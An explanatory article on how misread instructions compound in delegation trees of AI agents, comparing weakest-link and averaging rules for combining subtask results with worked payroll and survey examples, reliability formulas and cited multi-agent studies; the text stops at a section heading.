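# Weakest-link and averaging rules for combining subtask results in delegation trees

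## What is a delegation tree, and what does combining results mean?

A delegation tree is a way of dividing work among agents. One agent takes on a task, splits it and passes the parts to others, any of which may split its part again. Results return up the same branches, and each agent that split its work combines the results it receives. Building firms work this way, with a main contractor, subcontractors and their subcontractors. AI agents increasingly do too. These are language models with software that lets them plan a step, act through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, look at the outcome and continue.

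Each time one agent passes instructions to another, the receiver may misunderstand them. How much harm this does depends heavily on how the parts of the work fit together, and also on the shape of the delegation tree. A single misread part ruins some products, but in others it changes the result only slightly, and mistakes in opposite directions may partly offset each other.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation more broadly, as a series of decisions about who does what that also includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, along with "clarity of intent". Only clarity of intent is relevant here, specifically whether the first agent's intent is preserved as tasks are passed down the tree.

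### A payroll program in 64 pieces

Suppose a company asks an AI agent for a payroll program. That agent is the root, the top of the tree, which receives the request and delivers the final product. It splits the program into four parts (ordinary wages, holiday pay, deductions, and payments into staff bank accounts) and gives each part to a child agent. Each child splits its part into four jobs. For holiday pay, these might be calculating how much leave each person has earned, calculating what a day of leave is worth, recording the leave people take, and paying out unused leave when someone quits. The 16 agents that receive these jobs each split theirs into four again, and the 64 agents at the bottom write the code. An agent that does its whole subtask itself is a leaf. N is the number of leaves, here 64.

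The fan-out, b, is the number of children each delegating agent has, here 4. A handoff occurs when a parent passes instructions to a child. The depth, D, is the number of handoffs between the root and a leaf, here 3. A tree is regular when every delegating agent has the same fan-out and every leaf is at the same depth. A regular tree has N = b^D leaves, which here gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

To count all the handoffs in the tree, M, go down level by level: 4 from the root, 16 from its children and 64 from theirs, or 84 altogether. Every agent except the root receives its instructions from exactly one parent, so the tree contains 85 agents. In general:

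M = b + b² + … + b^D = (b^(D+1) − b)/(b − 1)

The short form comes from multiplying the sum by b, which raises every power by one, and subtracting the original sum. The middle terms cancel, leaving (b − 1)M = b^(D+1) − b. The formula applies only when the fan-out is at least 2. With a fan-out of 1, the tree is a chain and M = D. With b = 4 and D = 3, M = (256 − 4)/3 = 84. About three quarters of these 84 handoffs go to leaves, but each leaf is only three handoffs from the root.

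Computer scientists use nearly the same picture. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train a model to hand parts of its task to fresh copies of itself. They describe each run as a rooted "execution tree" in which every node is one agent attempting one assigned task. The agents decide as they work how many children to create and what tasks to give them, up to a depth limit. The resulting trees can be lopsided, with one branch ending after a single handoff and another after several. The regular tree is an idealisation, convenient because b and D describe it completely.

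### Misreading a task and botching it

An interpretive error occurs when a child misreads what its parent meant. For example, the root might use "holiday pay" to mean the wages staff receive while on leave, but its child could reasonably read it as the higher rate staff earn for working on a public holiday. An execution error occurs when a node understands what its parent meant but does the task incorrectly. Even if the child reads "holiday pay" correctly, a leaf further down, asked for the value of one working day of leave, might divide a yearly salary by 365 instead of by the number of working days.

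*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which classifies the failures of AI teams, makes the same distinction. It has one category for agents that misunderstand a question and another for errors of calculation and rounding. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of each, from a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, sends factual questions to other agents that search the web. In one run, the orchestrator needed the release year of a book called *The Calamity Club*, but it assumed the book was a film and asked for the year of the "most notable film or short film" with that title. In another run, the searching agent had the right question, about economic growth, but couldn't open a page it needed because the site blocked bots.

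The agent that went looking for a film correctly read a brief that was already wrong. As with a misread brief, the child works on something other than what the person at the top asked for because of a mistake made at a handoff. It therefore makes sense to count both bad briefs and misread briefs in the error rate, ε, which is the probability that a given handoff introduces an interpretive error.

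A brief can also mislead by what it leaves out. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, imagine a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent a message that is accurate but omits the departure airport and the class of seat. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually correct, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues propose using a form with fixed fields, so that a blank stops the booking until someone fills it in.

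Interpretive errors can also spread a long way. If a leaf misreads its instructions, one piece in 64 is wrong. If the first-level child misreads "holiday pay", it writes four briefs about public-holiday rates, its children write 16 more, and those 20 agents build a quarter of the program to the wrong instructions, even if they make no mistakes of their own. This is an inherited error, a misreading high in the tree that every agent below it receives as its instructions. Testing may not expose it, because an agent that tests its work does so against the brief it was given. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak on a chain of planner, executor and critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

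### Two rules for putting the parts together

An aggregation rule is the way subtask results determine the value of the final product.

Under the weakest-link rule, one failed part makes the whole fail. For example, a car with a broken fuel pump won't run, however good its other parts are. The payroll program roughly follows this rule too. If it calculates holiday pay on the wrong basis, it pays people the wrong amounts, and the company can't use it. The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model is the best-known mathematical version of the rule.

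Under the averaging rule, each part contributes a share of the result, so an error in one part affects the result only in proportion to that share. Suppose the company wants to know how many hours its staff worked last year. In the same tree of 85 agents, each of the 64 leaves counts the hours at one branch office, and the counts are added into a survey total. If one leaf mistakenly includes lunch breaks, its figure might be one eighth too high. If the branches are of similar size, the total is then too high by one part in 512, which hardly anyone would notice.

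Sometimes the rule depends only on how the customer uses the answers. Stojanovska and colleagues ask for the publication years of five books at a time and score each reply by the share of years it gets right, so a reply with one wrong year scores 80%. A customer who needed every year to be correct would give the same reply a zero.

Designers can also build the combining rule into the system. *ReAcTree* (2025) describes trees of AI agents in which special nodes between a parent and its children control the order in which the children run and how their outcomes pass upward. The idea comes from behaviour trees, a technique in robotics and game programming, where a "sequence" node succeeds only if all its children succeed. This is the weakest-link rule. A "fallback" node follows nearly the opposite rule and succeeds as soon as one child does. So there are other rules besides weakest-link and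 averaging, and one tree may apply different rules at different levels.

### How current AI products delegate

Ordinary customers can build a tree like the payroll one. In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, the model that talks to the user can start subagents, and these can start their own, up to three layers below the main conversation by default, which gives a depth of 3. According to Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context, so it does not see the user's conversation or the files its parent has read. It works from a message in which the parent summarises the task, and it returns a summary of what it found or did. Something the user mentioned in passing therefore reaches a leaf of the payroll tree only if three agents in a row include it in their messages.

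There are exceptions. Most subagents also load the project's file of standing instructions, regardless of what the parent writes. One kind of subagent, called a "fork", inherits the entire conversation but cannot create further forks.

Claude Code runs at most 20 subagents at once by default but doesn't limit the total. For bigger jobs, Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes scripts that coordinate dozens to hundreds of agents, with a cap of 1,000 per run. The tool warns users when a run schedules more than 25 agents, so a job with 84 subagents would be large by Anthropic's standard but well below the cap.

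Other products follow the same pattern. In OpenAI's version, each subagent has its own context, and the main agent coordinates the work and combines the results. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a developer guide from mid-2026, names the top agent "/root" and sets no fixed limit on depth. But OpenAI's *Subagents*, written for the coding tool Codex, set the default depth at 1 and warned that a higher setting could turn broad instructions into repeated fan-out. The open-source agent OpenClaw calls an agent at the maximum depth a "leaf" and allows each agent five active children by default. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a default depth of 5, so a tree of that depth with five children for every agent above the leaves would have 3,125 leaves, if other limits on the system did not stop it first.

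How people use products may differ a good deal from what the products allow. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately built systems of connected agents, with coding the main exception. Some of the customer-facing systems they describe pass on the original request in full, which leaves little room for misreading it.

### Why the rule matters when nobody reads the handoffs

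Few people will read 84 briefs. A user of Anthropic's workflows can open any agent and see the prompt it received, but the run continues while they read and does not stop for sign-off between stages. OpenAI's event stream for developers does not provide a full transcript of the messages between agents. More access would not ensure careful review. Reid and colleagues point out that people reviewing fast, high-volume work by agents tend to over-trust it, and that repeated requests for approval wear them down until they approve by reflex.

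The person at the top often sees only their original request and the finished product. How far they should trust the product depends on the aggregation rule. If the product is a survey total, a few misread briefs near the bottom of the tree are tolerable, so the unread handoffs are a modest concern. If it is a payroll program, they can be confident in it only if they are confident in every handoff, including those nobody read.

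### The starting assumptions

The simplest models of delegation trees make three assumptions. Errors are independent, so a new mistake at one handoff does not change the chance of a new mistake at another. Every handoff has the same error rate ε, whether it passes down a quarter of the program or one small function. Finally, no agent catches mistakes by asking what a brief means, reviewing another's work or noticing partway through that the job makes no sense.

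The models also ignore execution errors and assume that parents combine results faithfully, which they do not always do. In a trace quoted by Stojanovska and colleagues, a subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator recalled the year as 2022 and concluded that the subagent was wrong.

Current products do not fit the three main assumptions well. In Claude Code, a nested subagent runs by default on the same model as its parent, so agents may well all misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way. Broad briefs near the root are probably easier to misread than narrow ones near the leaves. Anthropic's workflows can also have independent agents check and challenge each other's findings before anyone reports them. The assumptions keep the arithmetic short, and later sections relax them.

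## How often does one misreading spoil the whole when every part must be right?

In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 1993), Kremer proposed the O-ring model to show how small differences in workers' skill could produce enormous differences in income between countries. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components but exploded because the temperature at launch made one kind, the O-rings that sealed its rocket joints, malfunction.

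### Kremer's production function

Making a product takes n tasks. A worker's quality at a task, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that one can expect it to keep if that worker does the task. Expected output is then

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

Here k is the amount of capital, α sets how strongly output depends on capital, and B is the output per worker with one unit of capital when every task is done perfectly. Only the product of the q's matters for delegation, since the other terms set the value of a flawless result.

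Kremer gives three readings of q = 0.95. The worker might do the task perfectly 95% of the time and make the product worthless the other 5%. Or the worker might always do it slightly badly, so the product keeps 95% of its value. Or the worker might do it perfectly half the time and make a mistake the other half that cuts the product's value to 90%.

With ten such tasks, the expected value is 0.95^10, about 60% of the maximum, under all three readings, but the products customers get differ. Under the first reading, about six products in ten are perfect and the rest are worthless. Under the second, every product is worth 60% of the maximum. Under the third, nearly all have several small flaws, and most are worth between half and three quarters of the maximum. A misread brief in the payroll program is closest to the first reading, because it leaves the company with a program it can't use.

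Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that a firm can't substitute quantity for quality, so two mediocre chefs, copywriters or quarterbacks don't add up to one good one. In a delegation tree, the second assumption rules out getting one reliable answer by giving the same subtask to several unreliable agents. Kremer mentions tasks where a second worker helps, such as flying an aeroplane with a backup pilot, but leaves them to a different production function.

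Because the qualities are multiplied, a small change in every task has a large effect on the product. Raising every q from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the ten-task product from 60% of its maximum value to 90%. Halving the quality of two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, cuts output by 75%, however well the other tasks are done.

In this basic version, nobody notices a mistake in time to stop work. Kremer also describes a variant in which workers catch defects between stages. One of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands only if the figure was acceptable. Suppose a workshop starts 1,000 canvases and each of three stages succeeds 90% of the time. It produces about 729 good paintings with or without inspection, because in this variant a mistake destroys the item. Inspection only saves labour, since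 the three stages handle 1,000, 900 and 810 canvases instead of 1,000 each. Late mistakes waste the most because they destroy the work of every earlier stage. Kremer shows that the most skilled workers therefore work at the later stages.

### From tasks to handoffs

In a delegation tree, the handoffs take the place of Kremer's tasks. A child reads its brief correctly with probability 1 − ε. If misreadings are independent, two children both read theirs correctly with probability (1 − ε)². Each further handoff multiplies the result by 1 − ε again, so the chance that nobody in the tree misreads anything is

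P(clean) = (1 − ε)^M

The payroll tree has 84 handoffs. If each has a 1% chance of being misread, the probability that a run has no misreadings is 0.99^84, or 43%. The average run contains only 0.84 misreadings, but 57% of runs contain at least one.

When ε is small, the chance that every part is right depends almost entirely on the average number of misreadings, εM. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) likewise proves that the chance of getting all N steps of a reasoning process right is exactly (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). For the payroll tree, the approximation e^(−εM) gives e^(−0.84), also 43%.

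Multiplying the 64 leaves' separate chances of being right underestimates the chance that all of them are right, because their paths share upper handoffs. Three handoffs separate the root from each leaf, so a leaf's instructions are right with probability 0.99³, or about 97%. Raising 97% to the 64th power, one factor per leaf, gives only about 15%. Sixteen leaves depend on the single brief about holiday pay, so this calculation counts the risk of misreading that brief 16 times.

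Bigger trees need much more reliable reading:

| Tree | Leaves | Handoffs | Clean at ε = 1% | Clean at ε = 0.1% | Error rate needed to be clean 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 4, D = 3 | 64 | 84 | 43% | 92% | 1 in 800 |
| b = 10, D = 3 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 1 run in 70,000 | 33% | 1 in 10,500 |
| b = 5, D = 5 | 3,125 | 3,905 | practically never | 2% | 1 in 37,000 |

The tree with a fan-out of 10 slightly exceeds Anthropic's cap of 1,000 agents per workflow run. The last row shows the tree that OpenClaw's default limits on depth and children allow.

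Doubling the number of handoffs squares the success probability, because (1 − ε)^(2M) is (1 − ε)^M multiplied by itself. A payroll tree with 168 handoffs would have no misreadings 18% of the time, and one with 336 about 3% of the time. A tree that succeeds 99% of the time loses only one percentage point when its handoffs double, while one that succeeds 43% of the time loses about 25.

The same arithmetic makes small improvements in accuracy valuable. Wang, Wen and colleagues (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026) calculate that the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps with 99% accuracy per step, and at 693 steps with 99.9%. A model with the higher accuracy would score less than one percentage point better on a test of single steps, yet it could handle a tree ten times as large with the same chance of a flawless run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes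 this argument about language models in general, and warns that scores on short tasks can mislead people about the value of further progress if they care about how long a task a model can finish.

### Where the error happens

The formula uses the number of handoffs but not their positions in the tree. One misreading makes the payroll program unusable, whether a leaf misreads its brief or the first-level child misreads "holiday pay". Making any one handoff perfectly reliable, at the top or the bottom, raises the payroll tree's chance of success from 43.0% to 43.4%. However, repairing a misreading higher in the tree means redoing more work.

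So someone with limited time to read briefs gains little by concentrating on those near the top. If a person reads and corrects all 20 briefs above the leaf level, only the leaves can err, and the chance of a clean result is (1 − ε)^N, which is 0.99^64, or 53%. That is only ten percentage points higher than without the corrections, because most of the handoffs, and so most of the risk, are at the bottom. In the tree with a fan-out of 10, perfect briefs above the leaves would raise the clean rate at ε = 0.1% from 33% to only 37%.

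Kremer's model gives a reason to be careful about counting handoffs as tasks, because its n does not rise when a firm merely divides the same work more finely. If one worker puts on the bolt and another the nut, there is no reason to expect more mistakes than if one worker did both. A waiter's job could count as one task with a q of 0.97, or as three (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the check) with a q of about 0.99 each.

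Dividing work among more agents can add risk because each new agent needs a brief, which it may misread. The added risk depends on how ε, the chance that an agent misreads its brief, changes as the work is divided. If a parent replaces one brief with three and each is a third as likely to be misread, the total risk stays about the same. If the shorter briefs are as easy to misread as the long one, the risk roughly triples. The formula with a fixed ε assumes the second case, so it probably overestimates the risk in trees that divide work into very simple jobs.

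### Does the multiplication hold for AI agents?

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, tested the multiplication of success probabilities on a bookkeeping task. They had a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, keep the running balance of 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. In one arrangement, a single agent did the whole ledger. In the other, a fresh agent took over after every five transactions, working from the previous agent's note. Anchan and Sen measured failure rates for individual steps in the single-agent runs and for handoffs in separate trials. They then multiplied the success probabilities to predict how many ledgers the series of agents would complete without a mistake. They left percentage fees out of this score because an agent that inherits a wrong balance gets the fee wrong even if its arithmetic is right.

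For ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, the predicted success rates were 61%, 27% and 7%, and the relay achieved 69%, 24% and 11%. The misses were under nine points and went in both directions, which is good for a prediction that used no results from the relay. But the experiment tested only one model on one task, and the agents formed a chain rather than a branching tree. Most of the predicted failures came from the bookkeeping rather than the notes, and the measured effect of a handoff was so uncertain that it could have been zero. The experiment therefore supports multiplying the probabilities but provides little information about the size of ε.

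The single agent did slightly better than predicted on the two shorter lengths, scoring 50% against a predicted 46% and 6% against a predicted 1%. Anchan and Sen point out that this would happen if its failures clustered on hard ledgers. Clustering helps under a weakest-link rule because a second fatal error in the same product does no further damage. *Product Rule*, a page in the software company PTC's reliability handbook, describes the extreme case, in which two components that must both work always fail together, so the pair is as reliable as one of them alone. If all 84 children in the payroll tree misread their briefs in exactly the same runs, 99% of runs would be clean instead of 43%.

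Dependence between misreadings could also lower the clean rate. If no run had more than one of the 84 misreadings, they would spoil 84% of runs. It is hard to think of a realistic tree that works this way, and shared models and prompts make misreadings more likely to cluster in the same runs. So if the value of ε is right, the product is more likely to understate the clean rate than to overstate it for most AI teams.

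Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, studied handoffs directly in 1,012 recorded runs of AI teams in which earlier researchers had labelled the failures. If each brief goes wrong independently with probability q, a run with h handoffs goes wrong somewhere with probability 1 − (1 − q)^h, so runs with more handoffs should go wrong more often. They did, although the evidence comes mainly from one of the five systems in the sample. A second system showed a weak trend in the same direction, and the number of handoffs hardly varied in the other three.

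This gives an estimate of about one misread brief in sixteen. At that rate, the payroll tree would produce a fully correct result in one run out of 200. The true share of correct runs is probably higher because, as Rong He notes, a run that is already going wrong tends to loop and log extra handoffs, which makes each handoff look riskier than it was.

The formula also does not account for recovery from errors, so Wang and colleagues treat it only as a baseline. To show the effect of recovery, they model a run in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an error still present has a 5% chance at each step of causing irreversible failure. Over 100 steps, the run avoids irreversible failure about 10% of the time if errors are never corrected, and about 60% of the time if each step has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error.

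These numbers are invented, and real teams may be worse at recovering. Wang and colleagues also had a language model analyse the full records of 95 failed runs. Some agent or tool had flagged a problem in 31% of them, but no response removed the error. A sample of failures would leave out most runs that recovered completely, so it can't be used to estimate how often recovery works.

### The product and the minimum

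The phrase "weakest link" suggests instead that the whole is exactly as good as its worst part. The designers of the V-1, a missile Germany developed during the Second World War, first assumed this, according to an account on the website Technocrazed. They then tried the average of the components' reliabilities, which was even less accurate. The University of St Andrews' *A brief history of reliability* describes how the first ten V-1s reportedly all failed despite high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a consultant on the project, worked out that if a system needs every component, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities. The Technocrazed account adds that the mathematician Erich Pieruschka helped formulate this law.

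When every component must work, the whole is less reliable than its weakest component because the stronger ones sometimes fail too. In a teaching example from the University of Texas, a stereo's CD player works with probability 0.97, its amplifier with probability 0.99 and each of its two speakers with probability 0.98. The whole stereo works with probability 0.92, below the CD player's 0.97.

Taking the minimum is correct for the parts' outcomes, though not for their probabilities. If each part scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the product of the scores and the lowest score are always the same, since both equal 1 only when every part is right. Both rules therefore give (1 − ε)^M as the probability that the whole is right.

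The product rule and a strict minimum give different results when a part can be partly right. If each of 64 parts keeps 95% of its value, as in Kremer's second reading, the whole keeps about 4% of its value under the product rule, because the small losses multiply. It keeps 95% under a strict minimum, because only the worst part counts.

Computer security often follows something close to a strict minimum rule. Suppose the company asks for every part of the payroll program to be "secure", and some of the 64 leaves interpret the word more strictly than others. An attacker will look for the least secure part, so the program is about as secure as that part, however careful the other leaves are.

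How bad the worst part is depends on how many there are. Suppose each leaf misses the intended level of strictness by a random amount that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The chance that a given leaf falls short by more than tσ shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2). With N leaves, about N × e^(−t²/2) of them should fall that far short. This number drops to one when t = √(2 ln N), so the worst leaf should fall short by roughly

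σ√(2 ln N)

*The Ball and the Box* (2026), a paper about computation in neural networks, proves that this rate of growth is correct. For N independent draws with σ = 1, the ratio of the lowest value to −√(2 ln N) approaches 1 as N increases.

The formula becomes accurate only slowly as the number of leaves grows, so it overshoots for trees of ordinary size. For 1,000 leaves it gives 3.72σ, whereas a numerical calculation by Grossmann gives 3.24σ. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper on random graphs, adds a correction term that makes the formula more precise. The corrected formula gives 3.27σ for 1,000 leaves, and 2.40σ for 64 leaves compared with 2.88σ from the rough formula.

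Going from 64 leaves to 1,000 therefore makes the worst part only a little over a third worse. But when errors are all-or-nothing and ε = 0.1%, the same change (from the payroll tree to the tree with a fan-out of 10) cuts the chance of a clean result from 92% to 33%.

Shared errors help here as well, because if every leaf has the same slightly lax idea of "secure", the worst part is no worse than the typical one. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives σ√(2 ln n) as an upper limit on the expected value of the largest of n normal errors, whether or not they are independent.

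The slow growth depends heavily on the bell curve, under which large errors are extremely rare. But misreadings can be large. A leaf might take "secure" to mean that its code should never crash, and ignore attackers. One such leaf is enough to ruin the program's security, and the chance of having at least one again depends on (1 − ε)^N. The all-or-nothing calculation is therefore usually safer to use for interpretive errors.

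### Errors that matter

Many misreadings do not spoil the whole. If a leaf's brief specifies dates written as "3 December" and the leaf writes "3/12", it has misread the brief, but the payroll program still pays everyone correctly. The chance of at least one error is therefore higher, perhaps much higher, than the chance of an unusable program. Rong He criticises part of his own model for treating any wrong item that reaches the root as a total failure, since one wrong fact in a long context usually doesn't make a task fail.

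The objection is right, and it changes the number that goes into the formula more than the formula itself. Let s be the share of misreadings serious enough to make the product unusable. The rate of consequential errors is sε, and the chance of a usable product is

P(usable) = (1 − sε)^M

If ε is 1% and one misreading in ten is serious, the payroll program is usable 92% of the time instead of 43%. Under the same assumptions, the tree with 1,110 handoffs is usable 33% of the time. Counting only serious misreadings divides the error rate per handoff by ten, but the larger tree has 13 times as many handoffs, which more than cancels the gain.

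Kremer's q can include the same adjustment, because it measures how much value the product keeps. If a misreading destroys a tenth of the value on average, then q = 1 − 0.1ε for each handoff, and the payroll program keeps 92% of its value on average. The same 92% could describe a program that is always worth 92% of a perfect one, which may be fine, or one that fails completely 8% of the time, which could leave staff unpaid.

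The value of s is hard to estimate. Rong He's estimate of one bad brief in 16 falls to about one in 43 if we count only the cases where agents drifted off the task or ignored what others told them. Neither figure shows how many of these failures made the final product unusable. As Rong He acknowledges, an agent that misunderstands its brief usually still returns something useful.

The share of serious errors probably also varies with height in the tree, so position can matter after all. A misreading near the root is more likely to be serious because it gives many agents wrong instructions. Suppose that in the payroll tree every misreading at the 20 upper handoffs is serious, but only a quarter of those at the 64 leaves are. With ε at 1%, the program is usable with probability 0.99^20 × 0.9975^64, or 70%. Correcting all 20 upper briefs would raise this to 85%, a gain of 15 points, compared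 with ten when every misreading was fatal.

All of this assumes that a single serious error ruins the product. Some products still work with one or two serious errors and fail only when there are more, so the chance of having none understates their chance of success.

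## When do errors average out, and which ones do not?

Many products tolerate errors better than the payroll program does. In the survey of hours worked at 64 branch offices, a count that is too high can offset one that is too low. How much of the error cancels depends on where in the tree the errors arise and whether they tend to go in the same direction.

### Independent errors

Suppose the 64 offices are the same size and leaf i's count is off by eᵢ per cent. The survey total is then off by the average of the 64 errors. Assume each error is zero on average and has variance σ². The variance is the average squared error, and its square root σ is the typical size of an error.

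If the errors are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, Nσ². (Squaring the sum also produces products such as e₁e₂, but these are positive as often as negative and average zero.) Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N²:

Var(average) = Nσ²/N² = σ²/N

The typical error of the average is therefore σ/√N. If each office's count is typically off by 4%, the total for 64 offices is typically off by 0.5%.

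*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives this derivation as the classic explanation of why groups of people can out-guess individuals. Their best-known example is Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The guesses were widely scattered, but their median was within 0.8% of the true weight. The explanation holds only if people's errors average zero and people do not influence one another. Agents in a delegation tree do not meet the second condition, because they take instructions from the same parents.

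### Errors that many leaves inherit

Now suppose every handoff adds an error to the child's understanding of "hours worked". For example, one first-level child might count paid breaks, while another leaves out some overtime. Everyone below a child inherits its error. Assume the errors at the 84 handoffs are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². A leaf's count then contains three errors, one for each handoff on its path from the root, so its variance is 3σ².

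The variance of the average over all 64 leaves is the sum of the variances contributed by each level of the tree. An error at one of the four first handoffs reaches 16 leaves and shifts the average by a quarter of its size, so each of these handoffs contributes σ²/16 and the four together contribute σ²/4. An error at one of the 16 handoffs below reaches four leaves and shifts the average by a sixteenth of its size, so those 16 together contribute σ²/16. The 64 handoffs to the leaves together contribute σ²/64.

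In general, level j has b^j handoffs, and each shifts the average by 1/b^j of its error. The level contributes b^j × σ²/b^(2j), or σ²/b^j, and the total is

Var(leaf average) = σ²(1/b + 1/b² + … + 1/b^D)

The error variance for the 64-leaf tree is 0.328σ². Averaging 64 independent errors of variance σ² would give 0.016σ², 21 times smaller. If each handoff adds a typical error of 4%, the survey total is typically off by 2.3% instead of 0.5%. The gap is partly because each leaf carries three errors instead of one, but 64 independent leaves with three errors each would still give only 0.047σ², a seventh of the tree's variance.

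In the survey, the four handoffs from the root produce 76% of the variance, and the 64 handoffs to the leaves produce less than 5%. Correcting the root's four briefs cuts the variance to 0.078σ² and halves the typical error, while correcting the 64 briefs at the bottom would leave the variance at 0.313σ². Reading the root's briefs is therefore much more worthwhile in the survey than in the payroll program, where correcting all 20 upper briefs raised the chance of a clean run only from 43% to 53%.

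Adding leaves hardly helps either. If the company had thousands of offices and the 16 second-level agents divided them among more leaves, the last term would shrink towards zero, but the first two would stay the same. Adding a fourth level, with four children for each of the present leaves, would raise the variance slightly, to 0.332σ², because the new handoffs add their own errors. The variance cannot fall below σ²/b, the contribution of the first handoffs, however many leaves there are.

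### How many independent leaves is a tree worth?

Evolutionary biologists have the same problem when they use living species to estimate what a common ancestor was like. *Analysis of Comparative Data with Hierarchical Autocorrelation* (Ané, 2008) studies a standard model in which a trait, such as the diameter of a flower, drifts at random along every branch of the family tree. When a lineage splits, its descendants drift separately, but they all inherit the changes from before the split. The ancestor's trait corresponds to the intent at the root of a delegation tree, and the drift along a branch corresponds to the error at a handoff.

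Ané proves that any weighted average of living species' traits that estimates the ancestor's trait correctly on average has a variance of at least σ²t/k. Here k is the number of branches that leave the root, t is the length in time of the shortest of them, and σ² is the variance that drift adds per unit of time.

She also expresses the result as an effective sample size, nₑ, which is the number of independent species that would give an equally precise estimate. One species alone has variance σ²T, so nₑ independent ones would give σ²T/nₑ. Since this can't be less than σ²t/k,

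nₑ ≤ kT/t

The limit doesn't depend on the number of species. Living species carry information about the root only through the trait values that the k lineages had at time t after leaving it. Adding species within those lineages therefore can't provide more information about the root than measuring the k values directly would. Those values have independent errors of variance σ²t, so their average has variance σ²t/k.

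In a regular delegation tree every handoff adds the same variance, so t = 1, T = D and k = b. Ané's lower limit on the variance is then σ²/b, the same floor found above, and her formula for symmetric family trees becomes the sum 1/b + 1/b² + … + 1/b^D. The effective number of leaves is at most bD, which is 12 for the 64-leaf tree. The exact number is 3/0.328, or about nine. Unequal weights wouldn't raise the effective number, because equal weights are best in a regular tree.

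Real family trees can be even less informative. Ané calculates that 25 plant species in a study of flower size gave only as much information about the ancestor's flower as 5.54 independent species would. The margin of error was therefore more than twice as wide as it would be with 25 independent species. A tree of 49 mammal species was equivalent to 6.11 independent ones. In both cases, about 15 species gave nearly as much information as the full set, provided they came from as many of the early lineages as possible. By the same logic, someone who can check only a few of the survey's leaves should choose leaves under different first-level children.

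The other 55 leaves are still useful even when the effective sample size is nine. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (Bartoszek, 2018) points out that Ané's measure covers only information about the average. Comparisons between leaves can be much more reliable. Two offices whose leaves have the same parent inherit the same first two errors, which cancel when the company subtracts one count from the other. The difference has variance 2σ², compared with 6σ² for offices in different main branches. So the survey might be decent evidence of which of two neighbouring offices worked more, even if it is poor evidence of the staff's total hours.

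### Errors that only lose value

The errors discussed so far could go in either direction, but many misreadings have no opposite error that could cancel them. If a leaf counts employees instead of hours, its parent has to discard the result, and no other leaf's mistake can make up for the missing hours.

Suppose that a leaf with wrong instructions contributes nothing and every other leaf contributes its full share. All D handoffs on a leaf's path go well with probability (1 − ε)^D, so the expected share of the value that the tree loses is

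1 − (1 − ε)^D

With ε at 1% and a depth of 3, this is about 3%. It doesn't shrink as the number of leaves grows, because a bigger tree of the same depth has the same proportion of bad leaves. It also doesn't depend on whether misreadings in different branches are independent, because the expected value of a total is always the sum of the expected values of its parts.

The loss varies a lot between runs. In 43% of runs the survey loses nothing. In about 4%, at least one first-level child misreads its brief, and the survey loses a quarter of its offices or more. The standard deviation of the loss is 5.6 percentage points, compared with 2.1 if 64 leaves each had an independent 3% chance of failing.

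The economist Oliver Williamson used the same formula in 1967 to argue that a firm can grow profitably only up to a certain size. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reports that Williamson let α stand for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. A firm with n levels has n − 1 steps from top to bottom, so it loses a fraction 1 − α^(n−1) of the top manager's intentions. If a boss receives 90% of the instructions intact and passes on 95% of those intact, 85.5% reach the worker. Hiring more workers increases the loss only if the firm needs another level of managers to supervise them.

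Williamson assumed that a garbled instruction is never repaired further down the chain. The economists Marris and Mueller argued that errors grow in proportion to the length of the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call this illogical, because garbling can only damage the part of a message that is still intact. The disagreement hardly matters for a short chain with few errors. Three handoffs that each garble 1% lose 3% if errors grow proportionally, and 2.97% if each handoff damages only what is still intact. The two sides may also have different kinds of error in mind. Marris and Mueller treat a message as a number to which each level adds an error. When such errors are independent, their variance does grow in proportion to the number of handoffs, as it did for the leaf with variance 3σ².

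Rong He applies the value-losing rule to AI teams, in a model where a misread brief loses everything below it in the tree. At his estimate of one bad brief in 16, three handoffs would lose 17% of the value, whether the tree had 64 leaves or 6,400. That figure is probably too high, since misdirected agents often return something useful. Rong He's measurements suggest that more value is lost on the way back up, when agents summarise what they have received. In recorded runs of AI research agents, when a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it in its next message only 57% of the time. Some of those results may not have deserved a mention, but if summaries between agents lose even roughly as much, they do far more damage than misread briefs.

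### Why a shared bias survives averaging

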